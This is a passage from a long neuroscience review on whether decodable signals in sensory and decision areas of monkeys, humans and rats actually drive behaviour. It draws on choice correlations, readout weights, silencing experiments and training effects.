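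VIP may still affect heading judgements in other conditions. Cheng and Gu cite an experiment by Zhang and Britten in which stimulating VIP biased these judgements while the monkeys made smooth eye movements. *A Causal Role of Area hMST for Self-Motion Perception in Humans* describes VIP's causal role as not fully resolved. The conflict is clearest in the standard task, where the monkey keeps its gaze fixed.

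### How an unused neuron can predict a choice

The standard theory treats the brain's estimate of heading as a weighted sum. Let r_k be the activity of neuron k, measured from its average for straight-ahead motion, and let w_k be the weight that later stages give it. The estimate is

ŝ = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_N r_N = wᵀr

A neuron with a weight of zero has no influence on the estimate. The covariance matrix Σ describes the neurons' noise, which is how their activity varies when the stimulus is constant. Its diagonal entries are the variances of single neurons, σ_k², and its other entries measure how much each pair of neurons varies together.

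Choice correlation, C_k, is the correlation between r_k and ŝ over many presentations of the same stimulus. As with any correlation, it is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. The covariance of r_k with the weighted sum is entry k of the product Σw, and the variance of the sum is wᵀΣw, so

C_k = (Σw)_k / √(σ_k² wᵀΣw)

The numerator sums the weights of all the neurons, each multiplied by that neuron's covariance with neuron k, so neuron k's own weight appears in only one term.

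Suppose that two neurons each have a variance of 1 and a noise correlation of 0.8, and that the brain reads only the first, so w = (1, 0). Then Σw = (1, 0.8) and wᵀΣw = 1, which gives choice correlations of 1 and 0.8. Silencing the second neuron would not affect the estimate, but its activity still predicts the estimate well. If the noise is normally distributed and the animal chooses left or right according to the sign of the estimate, a choice correlation of 0.8 corresponds to a choice probability of about 0.88. Real neurons are much less predictive. The mean choice probability of 0.55 in MT corresponds to a choice correlation of only about 0.11.

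A neuron can also affect a choice without predicting it. Suppose that, of the same two neurons, the first responds to heading and the second carries only noise. An efficient readout would subtract some of the second neuron's activity to cancel the noise they share. The best weights are (1, −0.8), which reduce the variance of the estimate from 1 to 0.36. The choice correlations are now 0.6 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, but silencing the second would make the judgements worse.

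### Working back from choice correlations to weights

In principle, researchers can run the calculation in reverse. Haefner and colleagues showed in 2013 that, for a simple feedforward readout, choice correlations reveal the weights if the noise covariance is known. In matrix form,

w ∝ Σ⁻¹SC

where S is a diagonal matrix of the neurons' standard deviations and C is the list of choice correlations. Putting in the values 1 and 0.8 from the first example returns weights of (1, 0), as it should.

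Σ, the covariance of the neurons' noise, is hard to measure. A population of 1,000 neurons has almost 500,000 pairs, and some of the relevant pairs may span different brain areas. Without good measurements, different explanations can fit the same choice signals. *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements* (Gu, Angelaki and DeAngelis, 2014) simulated the choice probabilities of MSTd neurons. Models that relied on correlated noise could account for the neurons' unusual pattern, and so could models that relied on weighting some neurons more heavily than others.

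Pitkow and colleagues (2015) used a test that avoids measuring the covariance. Let f′_k be the change in neuron k's average activity per degree of heading. The best linear weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹f′. Multiplying them by Σ cancels the covariance in the numerator of the choice correlation, leaving

C_k = ϑ / ϑ_k

Here ϑ is the animal's threshold, and ϑ_k = σ_k / f′_k is the threshold of an observer who sees only neuron k. If the monkey's threshold is 2° and the neuron's is 20°, the neuron's choice correlation should be 0.1. Intuitively, when the brain reads its neurons efficiently, those with more information should correlate more with the choice, a point *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* also makes. So even in this ideal case, choice correlation measures how informative a neuron is on its own, not how much weight the brain gives it.

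In MSTd, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues found choice correlations consistent with the predicted values, at 1.11 times those values for real motion and 1.24 times for optic flow. Neither ratio differed significantly from 1. In VIP, the ratios were 2.37 and 1.98, so VIP neurons predicted choices about twice as well as they would if the brain combined all its information efficiently. In *A general decoding strategy explains the relationship between behavior and correlated variability*, Ni, Huang and colleagues (2022) propose that a readout may be inefficient because observers use a single set of weights for many kinds of stimulus instead of the best weights for the task at hand.

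### Two opposite readouts that fit the data

To infer how the brain was combining the areas, Lakshminarasimhan's group treated each as supplying a single estimate:

ŝ = a_M ŝ_M + a_V ŝ_V

The weights for MSTd and VIP, a_M and a_V, add up to 1, so silencing one area sets its weight to 0 and the other's to 1. This simplification let the researchers combine choice correlations with the effects of silencing without measuring the noise shared by each pair of neurons. But the answer still depended on what kind of noise they assumed.

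In the extensive-information model, a larger population always carries more information, because a good readout can average out or cancel the noise. In the limited-information model, some of the noise looks exactly like a change in heading. This could happen if the signals that reach the cortex already contain the error. If those signals are wrong by one degree, all the neurons that receive them respond as if the heading were one degree different, so adding neurons does not help.

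The table gives their rounded estimates for real motion. The last three rows give thresholds calculated from those estimates. Each threshold is the square root of the combined estimate's variance, which is a_M² times the MSTd variance, plus a_V² times the VIP variance, plus 2a_M a_V times the covariance.

| | Extensive information | Limited information |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the MSTd estimate (square degrees) | 15 | 5 |
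| Variance of the VIP estimate | 45 | 38 |
| Covariance of the two estimates | 0 | 10 |
| Best ratio of MSTd weight to VIP weight, ignoring sign | 2.8 | 9 |
| Ratio inferred for the monkeys | 0.8 | 14 |
| Threshold with both areas active | 4.1° | 2.4° |
| Threshold with VIP silenced | 3.9° | 2.2° |
| Threshold with MSTd silenced | 6.7° | 6.2° |

Both models predict that silencing VIP will make little difference, but for opposite reasons. In the extensive-information model, the brain gives VIP more weight than MSTd even though VIP's estimate is noisier. Silencing VIP removes some useful information, but it also stops the brain from over-relying on the noisier source, and the two effects nearly cancel. In the limited-information model, the brain hardly uses VIP. VIP neurons still predict choices because they share noise with MSTd, like the unused neuron in the first example.

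The same null result is therefore compatible with VIP having either more influence than MSTd or almost none. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues think the second possibility is much more likely. In the extensive-information model, the brain would use less than 1% of the information available in 1,000 neurons, whereas in the limited-information model it uses about 80%. The extensive-information model also needs the noise in the two areas to be almost uncorrelated, because otherwise silencing VIP should have improved the monkeys' judgements. These reasons for preferring the limited-information model are good but indirect, since the recordings did not include the correlations between the areas.

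Experimenters could help distinguish the two models by silencing VIP gradually. The first model predicts that judgements would improve before getting worse again. With the values in the table, the threshold would fall from 4.1° to about 3.4° and then rise to 3.9°. The second model predicts almost no change. Recording from MSTd while VIP is silent would also help, because choice correlations there should roughly double in the first model and stay about the same in the second.

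Neither model fits the effect of silencing MSTd very well. With the rounded values, the threshold for real motion rises by more than 60% in both models, compared with less than 20% in the monkeys. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues suggest that the muscimol may have silenced MSTd only partly, or that a third area may contribute. Simulations in Gu's 2012 paper support a contribution from another area. Losing part of a single area that served both cues would have raised the thresholds for real motion and optic flow by the same proportion, but the optic flow threshold rose far more. Adding a second area dominated by vestibular signals reproduced this difference. Since a third area may contribute, with the parietoinsular vestibular cortex an obvious candidate, the weight ratios from a model with only MSTd and VIP are best taken as illustrations.

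### Signals that come back from the decision

Neural activity and choices can also become correlated in ways other than neurons influencing the choice. Macke and Nienborg list several in *Choice signals in sensory cortex*. The choice may affect the neuron through feedback, or another input may affect both. Sensory neurons may also influence one another, and events on the previous trial may affect both the neuron's activity and the next choice. Lueckmann, Macke and Nienborg (2018) tested the last explanation in V2, a visual area next to primary visual cortex, in *Can Serial Dependencies in Choices and Neural Activity Explain Choice Probabilities?* Removing the effects of earlier trials left choice probabilities largely unchanged.

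Nienborg and Cumming (2009) provide better evidence for feedback in *Decision-related activity in sensory neurons reflects more than a neuron's causal effect*. They recorded from V2 while showing monkeys a stimulus that varied randomly over time, which let them measure how strongly the stimulus influenced the decision at different points in the trial. If noise in V2 neurons were driving the choices, choice-related activity should have been strongest when the stimulus had the most influence, since the noise and the stimulus would both affect the choice through the same neurons. Instead, the two measures changed in opposite directions during the trial.

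*Predicting perceptual decisions from the activity of individual sensory neurons* describes two further findings that also fit a top-down influence resembling attention. One came from varying the size of the reward. The other was that neurons' gain, meaning how strongly they responded to the stimulus, differed between choices in a way that a purely feedforward account could not explain. Together, the three findings show that top-down signals contribute to choice-related activity, but they do not exclude a feedforward contribution.

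The mixture of feedforward and feedback influences may differ even between neighbouring areas of the same brain. *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* reports that in one monkey, choice signals in V2 began early and stayed roughly constant, which fits an early feedforward contribution. In primary visual cortex, their timing strongly suggested feedback. *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses* (Chicharro, Panzeri and Haefner, 2021) bases its theory of choice probability on a model that includes both influences.

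Feedback could explain VIP's strong choice signals, but it also creates a problem with how researchers measure them. In a heading task, rightward motion usually leads to a rightward choice, so a neuron that only receives a signal about rightward choices will appear to prefer rightward headings. If researchers use this apparent preference to calculate choice probability, the result is bound to be above 0.5. In *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons*, Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2017) simulated 300 neurons whose heading and choice signals were unrelated and found a mean choice probability of 0.63.

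To separate the two signals in real neurons, they modelled each neuron's firing as

firing rate = β_heading × heading + β_choice × choice + constant

Zaidel and colleagues calculated how strongly firing was related to heading once choice was accounted for, and to choice once heading was accounted for. Heading signals dominated in MSTd and choice signals in VIP. A VIP neuron's preferred heading generally didn't predict its preferred choice. Some neurons fired more for leftward headings but also more before rightward choices. For some of the neurons, they also had recordings made while the monkey held its gaze and had nothing to decide. Preferences measured this way predicted VIP neurons' heading signals during the task, but not their choice signals. They conclude that the choice signals in VIP probably come from top-down feedback.

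Yu and Gu's stimulation experiment included neurons whose preferred direction of motion conflicted with the choice that went with higher firing. Stimulation tended to push choices towards the preferred direction of motion. This is good evidence that later stages use these neurons according to their response to the stimulus, but it applies only to the areas where stimulation had an effect, which did not include VIP.

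Lakshminarasimhan, DeAngelis, Angelaki and colleagues doubt that simple feedback can explain the VIP data. If a neuron receives a copy of the brain's estimate with added noise, the noise weakens the neuron's heading signal and its choice correlation by the same proportion, so C_k still equals ϑ / ϑ_k. The observed values in VIP were about twice as large. This rules out the simplest kind of feedback, but it is less convincing against the signals that Zaidel's group described. When a neuron's heading and choice preferences oppose each other, they partly cancel in its tuning curve. The neuron then looks uninformative about heading while its activity still predicts the choice, which would push its choice correlation above the prediction. A more direct test is to remove an area's influence on behaviour and see whether its choice signals remain, as Hou and colleagues did in visual cortex.

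### A decoder's weights and the pattern that carries the signal

A large weight in a researcher's decoder does not necessarily mean that the neuron carries the signal, as Haufe and colleagues explained in a 2014 paper on linear models in brain imaging. A decoder's weights specify how to combine activity to recover a signal. They can differ greatly from the activity pattern, which is how much each unit's activity changes when the signal changes.

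Suppose that unit 1 carries a signal s plus some noise n, and unit 2 carries only the same noise:

x₁ = s + n
x₂ = n

Subtracting unit 2's activity from unit 1's leaves s, so a decoder with weights (1, −1) recovers the signal perfectly. If each unit also has a little noise of its own, the best weights change slightly, for instance to about (1, −0.99) when the private noise has 1% of the variance of the shared noise. But when s increases by 1, unit 1 rises by 1 and unit 2 stays the same, so the activity pattern is (1, 0). Anyone who treated the weights as a map of the signal would conclude that unit 2 carries as much of it as unit 1, with the opposite preference, when it carries none.

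For a linear decoder, the pattern can be calculated from the weights:

a = Σ_x w / var(ŝ)

Here Σ_x is the covariance of the recorded activity, including the variation caused by the signal, and ŝ is the decoder's output. If s and n are independent and each has variance 1, then Σ_x has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying Σ_x by the weights (1, −1) gives (1, 0), and ŝ has variance 1, so a = (1, 0).

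The formula for choice correlation contains the same product of a covariance matrix and a set of weights. Apart from a rescaling by each neuron's variability, choice correlations are the activity pattern that corresponds to the brain's own readout. A neuron's choice correlation can therefore be large even if the readout gives it no weight, or zero even if its weight is substantial.

The pattern is a better guide to where the signal is, but the decoder would do worse without unit 2. To imitate a stronger signal, experimenters should raise unit 1's activity and leave unit 2 alone. Pushing activity along the decoder's weights would also lower unit 2's activity, which the signal never does, and the effect on behaviour would depend on how the rest of the brain uses the two units. In language models, the directions that probes use differ from those that work for steering in the same way.

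### Decoding images of the human brain

In human studies, researchers usually decode from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Each measurement covers a voxel, a small block of tissue containing very many neurons. When researchers can decode something from many voxels in a brain area, they often treat this as evidence that the area represents it.

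Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false. They count an internal state as a representation only if it carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. A classifier can succeed even if the state plays no such role, because it uses any difference in the signal that helps it tell the experimental conditions apart.

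Their main example is the use of fMRI to decode the orientation of lines a person sees from activity in primary visual cortex, an area that neuroscientists understand unusually well. Neurons there with similar preferred orientations sit together in columns, but fMRI voxels are typically more than 2 millimetres across, too coarse to resolve the columns. The classifier might be using slight imbalances in how many columns of each kind fall within a voxel, large-scale biases in the area's map of the visual field, or responses to the edges of the stimulus. Researchers disagree about which, even though nobody doubts that the area represents orientation.

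The results for visual motion are harder to reconcile with the dictum. Classifiers decode the direction of motion more reliably from primary visual cortex than from the human counterpart of MT, even though fewer than half of the neurons in primary visual cortex are selective for direction, a much smaller share than in MT. Ranking the two areas by decoding accuracy would therefore put their roles in motion vision in the wrong order.

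In 2007, Williams, Dang and Kanwisher tried to find out which decodable patterns people use. Participants made difficult judgements about the category of objects. Both early visual cortex and the lateral occipital complex, an area that responds to object shape, contained information about the category. The pattern was stronger for correct answers than for mistakes only in the lateral occipital complex.

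The comparison goes further than decoding alone because it relates the pattern to performance, but it is still a correlation and has the same weaknesses as choice probability. Better attention on some trials could strengthen the pattern and improve the answers without the pattern causing the improvement. The negative result in early visual cortex is not decisive either, because the lateral occipital complex receives much of its information through early visual cortex. Ritchie and colleagues likewise argue that predicting behaviour is not enough to establish what an area represents.

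Feedback also complicates decoding in humans. Ritchie's group describes another experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which participants saw objects away from the centre of their gaze. The researchers could still decode the objects' shape from the part of primary visual cortex that represents the centre, which they took as evidence of feedback to that area. That conclusion does not depend on the dictum.

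The critique is strongest for fMRI, where it is hard to know what information a classifier uses. Recordings from single neurons make the source of the information clearer, and later brain areas could plausibly compute the kind of weighted sum that a linear decoder uses, but this shows only that the brain could read the signal this way. Ritchie and colleagues compare decoding studies with brain–machine interfaces, which decode brain activity to move a cursor or a prosthetic limb. The designers of these interfaces care mainly about whether the device works, and need not assume that the brain uses the same information as the decoder.

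## Signals that remain when their influence on behaviour is gone

Researchers can test more directly whether a signal influences behaviour by cutting or changing the route from one to the other and then recording the signal again. They have silenced neurons while still recording the input those neurons receive, silenced a separate structure that the behaviour also needs, and trained animals on a new task. The results suggest that a signal can stay decodable while it loses or gains a role in behaviour. Establishing this requires good evidence both that the signal stayed the same and that its role changed, and most of these experiments are more convincing on one point than on the other.

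### Choice signals in silenced visual cortex

Muscimol stops the neurons at a site from spiking, but it doesn't stop the input that contributes to the local field potential. If the field potential at a silenced site still predicts the monkey's choice, the correlation can't come from that site's neurons influencing the choice.

Hou and colleagues applied this logic to MT in two monkeys and V4 in two others. The MT monkeys judged the direction of dots that typically moved for 67 milliseconds. The V4 monkeys saw a noisy circular or radial pattern, then picked its match from two clear ones. Each electrode had 16 contacts and a thin tube for the drug, so the researchers could silence the same tissue they recorded from.

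They then divided the field potential into frequency bands. Power between 70 and 150 hertz, known as high gamma, closely follows the spiking of nearby neurons. Earlier work had linked lower frequencies more closely to feedback from other areas. The researchers calculated choice probabilities from the power in each band 50 to 250 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared. They also trained a linear decoder to identify the stimulus from high-gamma power.

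| Measure (chance is 0.5) | Before muscimol | After muscimol |
|---|---|---|
| High-gamma choice probability, both areas | 0.521 | 0.501 |
| Low-gamma choice probability (30 to 70 hertz), both areas | 0.526 | 0.521 |
| Accuracy of stimulus decoding, MT | 0.566 | 0.519 |
| Accuracy of stimulus decoding, V4 | 0.626 | 0.616 |

The high-gamma choice signal disappeared along with the spikes, while the low-gamma signal barely changed. Hou's group concluded that high gamma probably reflects sensory information that contributes to the decision, and that the low-gamma signal does not directly influence the decision.

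The low-gamma conclusion has the stronger support. A choice signal that survives without local spikes must come from outside the silenced tissue. The researchers acknowledge that it could be feedback, or noise shared with other visual areas that might inform the decision. However, the same input could have altered local spiking before the injection, and so affected the choice. The signal's survival shows that it can predict choices without acting through the silenced neurons, but it may still act through them in the intact brain.

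The case for high gamma is weaker. This band follows local spiking, so any choice signal in the spikes should disappear from it when the spiking stops. That would happen whether the spikes had influenced the decision or feedback from the decision had influenced the spikes. Timing didn't help to separate these possibilities, because choice signals emerged after about 101 milliseconds in high gamma and 110 in low gamma, and the difference was not reliable.

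V4 is perhaps the clearest example of a signal that remained after its influence on behaviour was gone. The decoder identified the pattern almost as well after the injection as before, although the tissue could no longer send that information anywhere. MT is a poor example, because the decoder there was only about 7 percentage points above chance before the injection and 2 points above it afterwards. The drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), but with so few sessions that is weak evidence of stability. Both decoders performed poorly, even though the researchers had selected strong stimuli and trials on which the monkeys answered correctly. They also trained a new decoder after each injection, so the V4 result shows that information about the stimulus remained, but not whether it kept the same form.

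The study was small, with eight pairs of sessions in MT and six in V4. The low-gamma result is also an average over animals that differed widely. Choice probability stayed clearly above chance in one MT monkey (0.532 before and 0.535 after) and one V4 monkey (0.565 and 0.538). In the other two it never exceeded 0.51, so they had little choice signal that could persist.

Many reported p-values are below 0.001, which overstates the evidence. Each monkey contributed only three to five pairs of sessions, and the test used to compare choice probabilities with chance cannot produce such small values from so few session averages. The analysis must have counted smaller units, such as individual frequencies, as separate observations, even though neighbouring frequencies tend to vary together. A model that allowed for differences between monkeys gave only marginal evidence (p = 0.049) that muscimol's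 effect on high-gamma choice signals differed across phases of the trial.

The choice probabilities are also hard to compare with those from spikes, because Hou and colleagues rescaled the power separately for each choice, subtracting that choice's median and dividing by its spread. In a simulation, two choices that differed only in average power then gave a value of 0.5, which they treated as correct. In the standard measure, a consistent difference in activity between choices should move the value away from 0.5. Their values therefore seem to reflect differences in the shape of the two distributions more than whether power was typically higher before one choice.

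The researchers also found the combination of power values, across all frequencies and contacts, that best separated the stimuli. They removed it and extracted the largest remaining pattern of variation. High gamma accounted for 62% of the stimulus combination before muscimol, and low gamma for 49% of the remaining pattern. They took this as a sign that the persistent choice signal is largely separate from the stimulus signal. But high gamma covers about 55% of the frequencies they analysed, so 62% is only slightly more than an even spread would give. They also extracted the remaining pattern without using the monkeys' choices, so it may not be the choice signal.

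Choice signals below 30 hertz also depended on the previous trial. Before the stimulus appeared, choice probability in this band was higher after unrewarded trials than after rewarded ones in three of the four monkeys. After muscimol, all four showed this difference. Hou and colleagues looked for signs that arousal was responsible but found none.

### Attention signals without the benefit of attention

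Muscimol blocks the recording site's output but also alters the signal there. Alexandre Zénon and Richard Krauzlis avoided this problem in 2012 by recording from visual cortex while they silenced the superior colliculus.

They studied covert attention, which means attending to something without looking directly at it. Neurons in visual cortex generally respond more strongly to a stimulus when the animal attends to it. Krauzlis, Lovejoy and Zénon (2013) write in *Superior Colliculus and Visual Spatial Attention* that researchers had generally assumed that if the colliculus helps control attention, it does so through the mechanisms that produce these stronger responses.

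There was already good evidence that the colliculus matters for attention as well as for eye movements. Weakly stimulating it improved monkeys' judgements of how dots were moving, but only when the dots were at the location the stimulated neurons represented. In a 2010 experiment, Lovejoy and Krauzlis showed monkeys two patches of moving dots and cued the relevant one. When they silenced the part of the colliculus that represented the cued patch, the monkeys tended to report the motion in the other patch. With only one patch on the screen, the same silencing caused only a minor impairment, so the monkeys could still see the motion.

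Zénon and Krauzlis used a similar display, in which monkeys had to press a button if the cued patch changed direction and ignore changes in the other. The researchers recorded from MT and the neighbouring medial superior temporal area (MST) before and during the silencing. The monkeys became much worse at detecting changes in the cued patch when it was in the affected part of the visual field. They still responded normally when it was elsewhere, so they did not have a general problem with pressing the button.

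The loss seemed to have little effect on the neurons in MT and MST. They still responded more strongly when the cue marked the patch in their receptive fields, and the other established signs of attention in their activity were intact. They also signalled the change in direction as well as before. Someone decoding the attended location from these neurons would probably have concluded that the monkey was still attending to the cued patch and should benefit from it.

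This is good evidence that attention signals in MT and MST are not enough to improve performance, though they may still be necessary. Herman, Arcizet and Krauzlis (2020) point out in *Attention-related modulation of caudate neurons depends on superior colliculus activity* that the task depends on motion signals from these areas. They suggest that silencing the colliculus changes how another part of the brain uses those signals.

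A partial loss of attention signals might also have gone unnoticed. Researchers commonly measure these signals as the difference in firing rate between the attended and unattended conditions, divided by the sum of the two rates. This index was about 0.05 in MT and MST, meaning that neurons fired about 10% more with attention. If silencing the colliculus had halved the effect, average firing would have changed by only about 5%, which is harder to detect than the same proportional loss in an area with stronger attention signals.

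### Where silencing the colliculus does change attention signals

Later work from Krauzlis's laboratory found areas where attention signals do depend on the colliculus. *Spatial Attention Deficits Are Causally Linked to an Area in Macaque Temporal Cortex* used fMRI to show that silencing the colliculus or the frontal eye field reduced attention signals most in a small region on the floor of the superior temporal sulcus, a groove in the temporal lobe. Reductions were smaller in the frontal eye field and parietal cortex. Silencing the temporal region directly caused similar attention deficits, so activity there affects behaviour.

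In *Midbrain activity supports high-level visual properties in primate temporal cortex*, Bogadhi, Katz and colleagues (2019) then recorded from neurons in this region. In some blocks, monkeys released a joystick when either of two moving patches changed direction. In others, they ignored the patches and reported when the central spot dimmed. The median neuron fired about 25% more when the monkeys attended to the patches (attention index 0.11). During silencing, this difference fell to about 13% (index 0.06), while the neurons' overall firing rates and tuning did not change. Their activity also became less predictive of whether the monkey would detect a change.

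The colliculus affected more than attention in this region. When the monkeys looked at pictures of objects with no attention task to perform, about 30% of the neurons responded selectively to at least one object before the colliculus was silenced, compared with 18% during silencing. This broader effect makes it harder to attribute the behavioural deficit specifically to the loss of an attention signal.

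Herman's group found an even clearer change in the head of the caudate nucleus, part of the basal ganglia, a group of structures involved in selecting actions. They silenced the colliculus on the same side of the brain as the recorded neurons in nine sessions and on the opposite side in four. In all 13 sessions, the monkeys detected fewer changes at the affected location. Silencing the same side reduced the share of neurons that preferred a cue in the opposite half of the visual field from 45% to 16%, and raised the share that preferred a cue on their own side from 16% to 34%. Some neurons were therefore still sensitive to the cue but had changed their preference. Silencing the opposite side did not significantly change either share.

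The frontal eye field also depends on the colliculus. In *Effects of inactivating primate superior colliculus on frontal eye field neurons* (Katz and Krauzlis, 2025), silencing the colliculus made monkeys miss more changes and reduced the effect of attention on firing in the frontal eye field. *Comparing frontal eye field and superior colliculus contributions to covert spatial attention* (Bollimunta, Bogadhi and Krauzlis, 2018) had shown that silencing either structure could impair attention. To compare the two fairly, the study measured the strength of each silencing by how much it changed saccades. Silencing the frontal eye field had to change saccades twice as much as silencing the colliculus did before it impaired attention.

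The frontal eye field result complicates the original explanation. In 2013, Krauzlis and colleagues argued that the frontal eye field was unlikely to be where silencing had its effect, because it sends feedback to visual cortex and a change in its activity should have appeared in the recordings there. It now seems that attention signals can weaken in the frontal eye field and remain intact in MT and MST. The remaining frontal activity may be enough to maintain the feedback.

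Another possible explanation is that the experiments made different comparisons. The 2012 study compared trials on which the monkey attended to one patch with trials on which it attended to the other. The frontal and temporal experiments compared attending to the patches with ignoring both, so their attention signals could partly reflect the change of task. The recordings also came from separate experiments, so it is difficult to tell whether the areas would have differed during the same silencing.

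The type of recording can also affect whether an attention signal appears to depend on the colliculus. Folkert, Katz and Krauzlis (2026), in *Attention-related LFP power in macaque FEF and fSTS*, measured field potentials while silencing the colliculus. The attention signal fell by about half in the frontal eye field but was relatively unaffected in the floor of the superior temporal sulcus, even though silencing had strongly affected spiking there. Researchers who recorded only field potentials in the temporal region might have wrongly concluded that its attention signals did not depend on the colliculus. The 2012 result is less open to this error because it was based on spikes, but some unmeasured property of MT activity may still have changed.

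The result also does not hold for visual cortex in every species. *Functional modulation of primary visual cortex by the superior colliculus* reports that silencing the colliculus in mice changes responses in visual cortex. The paper suggests that the cortex may have taken over computing which stimuli stand out during primate evolution. The difference may instead come from the kind of attention, since the monkeys were following instructions, whereas a conspicuous stimulus can attract attention without instructions.

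Krauzlis now takes a broader view than the 2012 result alone would suggest. In *Interactions between cortical and subcortical circuits for visual attention* (2025), he argues that midbrain circuits act on processing stages after early visual cortex, but that the evidence also allows for early changes in basic visual features and for flexible pooling of visual signals. This is a reasonable reading. The experiments show that a decoder trained on MT could miss a failure of attention that one trained on the caudate would probably detect, but they leave open which of the altered signals caused the monkeys to fail.

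### Training that changes which area monkeys use

An area can also lose its role without damage to the brain. Chowdhury and DeAngelis showed this in 2008 with two tests of depth vision in monkeys. *Structure and Function Come Unglued in the Visual Cortex* (Wallisch and Movshon, 2008) describes the experiment.

In the coarse task, the monkeys judged whether a surface hidden in a three-dimensional cloud of dots was nearer or farther than the point they were looking at. The depth difference was large, and the experimenters made the task harder by adding noise. In the fine task, the monkeys judged whether a disc of dots was in front of or behind the ring around it, and the experimenters made the task harder by reducing the depth difference.

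The monkeys learned the coarse task first, and injecting muscimol into MT impaired their performance. After they learned the fine task, similar injections impaired neither task. Recordings showed that learning the fine task had not changed the responses of MT neurons. A researcher decoding depth from MT should therefore have found the same information before and after this training, with no indication that the monkeys no longer needed MT for the coarse task.

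Chowdhury and DeAngelis propose that the parts of the brain that make the decision switched to a better source because MT was unreliable for fine depth. Candidates include V4 and inferior temporal cortex, where neurons carry information about relative depth. Once the monkeys were using that source, it was good enough for the coarse task as well.

This explanation fits the data, but the monkeys might still have used MT alongside other areas that could now do the task without it, as may have happened in the LIP experiments. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a stable signal can stop being necessary than that it can stop affecting behaviour at all.

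MT's original role may have resulted from training. Wallisch and Movshon note that the monkeys had learned to judge motion before or during their depth training, which would have encouraged them to use MT. With a different history, such as training on textures, they might never have relied on MT for depth. Wallisch and Movshon suggest training monkeys on two more similar depth tasks and mixing the tasks within a session to find out how quickly the brain can switch.

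MT's contribution to motion perception also changes with training, although it had seemed especially well established. In *The Contribution of Area MT to Visual Motion Perception Depends on Training*, Liu and Pack (2017) found that silencing MT either severely impaired monkeys' judgements of motion or had little detectable effect, depending on their recent training. McGill University, where the work was done, described MT as potentially "not important at all" after some kinds of training, but a small effect of silencing does not justify that description, for the same reason as in the depth experiment.

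Liu and Pack's stimulation results help to fill this gap. Depending on the training, stimulating MT either biased the monkeys' choices, as in the classic experiments, or only made their judgements noisier. If the monkeys in the second case had still been using MT's direction signals alongside those of other areas, stimulation should have produced some bias towards the stimulated neurons' preferred direction. The absence of this bias is better evidence of a change in readout than the silencing result alone. Liu and Pack conclude that training shifts the readout between MT and areas at earlier stages of visual processing.

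As in the depth result, training people on one version of a task seems to change which brain area they need for another. *Increase in MST activity correlates with visual motion learning* describes experiments with transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which magnetic pulses applied through the skull temporarily disrupt the cortex underneath. Without training, disrupting the human counterpart of MT impaired judgements of motion when 40% of the dots moved together, while disrupting visual area V3A impaired them when all the dots did. After people had trained with all the dots moving together, disrupting V3A affected both kinds of judgement, and disrupting the MT region no longer affected either.

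Training can also determine how much of an area's information the brain uses. *The flexible contribution of cortical area V4 to visual perception* reports an experiment on V4, which is organised into small patches whose neurons prefer particular features, such as certain shapes or colours. Monkeys learned to discriminate shapes, and the researchers then silenced parts of V4. When the training stimuli matched a patch's preferences, the monkeys developed a simple readout that ignored much of the information in V4. With other stimuli, they drew on a wider range of V4 neurons. A decoder trained on the whole area could do well in both cases, but in the first it would use information that the monkey did not.

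### Signals that gain a role

Training can give a brain area a new role as well as remove an existing one. For example, long practice at the motion task links each direction of motion to a particular eye movement. *Decision-related activity and movement selection in primate visual cortex* reports that MT neurons in trained monkeys fired more before saccades towards their receptive fields and less before saccades away from them. This difference arose through training and accounted for much of the neurons' choice probability.

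Silencing MT biased the monkeys' choices away from targets at the receptive fields of the silenced neurons, an effect separate from any loss of motion sensitivity. This suggests that MT activity had come to influence which movement the monkeys selected, and that the movement signal in MT was more than a by-product of the planned saccade.

In this case, unlike in the depth experiment, training produced the signal. The result shows that a new choice signal can acquire a causal role, but not that an unchanged signal can. The evidence that existing signals gain influence comes mainly from Liu and Pack, whose results went in both directions.

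How long such changes take also varies. Monkeys learn these tasks slowly, but Fetsch and colleagues suggest that the readout of MT adjusted over tens of minutes as monkeys adapted to the laser. A measurement of how much behaviour depends on an area may therefore become outdated within a single session, even if the area's activity hardly changes.

But researchers can't assume that the activity will stay the same. In several experiments, monkeys learned to judge direction, heading or depth with no change in the tuning or response strength of neurons in MT and MST. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, however, compared monkeys trained to discriminate objects with untrained ones. In the trained monkeys, neurons in inferior temporal cortex were more selective for objects, and a linear decoder could separate the objects more easily. Because the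 comparison was between different animals, some of the difference might have existed before training, but computer models of learning reproduced the changes well.

If training changes the signal, an old decoder may fail even when the area keeps its role in behaviour. Developers face the same difficulty when they train an AI model further. Refitting the decoder can restore its accuracy, but researchers would have to perturb the area again to test whether the animal still relies on it.

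## Optogenetic and drug silencing in rodents, set against brain-wide recording

The monkey experiments did not settle when an area contributes to a decision or how many other areas carry the same signal. Both questions are easier to study in rodents. Researchers can silence an area of a mouse or rat brain for a fraction of a second at a chosen point in the trial, and they can now record from hundreds of areas during a single task. They have found signals about choices and movements in many more areas than the animals seem to need. Some of these areas did matter, but at a different time, in a different task, or for learning rather than the current choice.

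### Two areas in rats that count clicks

In the Poisson clicks task, a rat keeps its nose in a central port while speakers on its left and right play clicks at random times, for up to a second. It then earns water by poking its nose into the port on the side that played more clicks. The experimenters know when each click occurred, so they can work out how much clicks at different times influenced the choice.

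Hanks, Kopec and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct relationships of parietal and prefrontal cortices to evidence accumulation*, recorded from the posterior parietal cortex (PPC) and the frontal orienting fields (FOF) during this task. The PPC is a possible counterpart of the monkey region that includes LIP, and the FOF may correspond to the monkey's frontal eye field. In both areas, many neurons fired differently before left and right choices. Their average firing changed gradually during the clicks, and faster when the evidence was stronger, much as it does in LIP.

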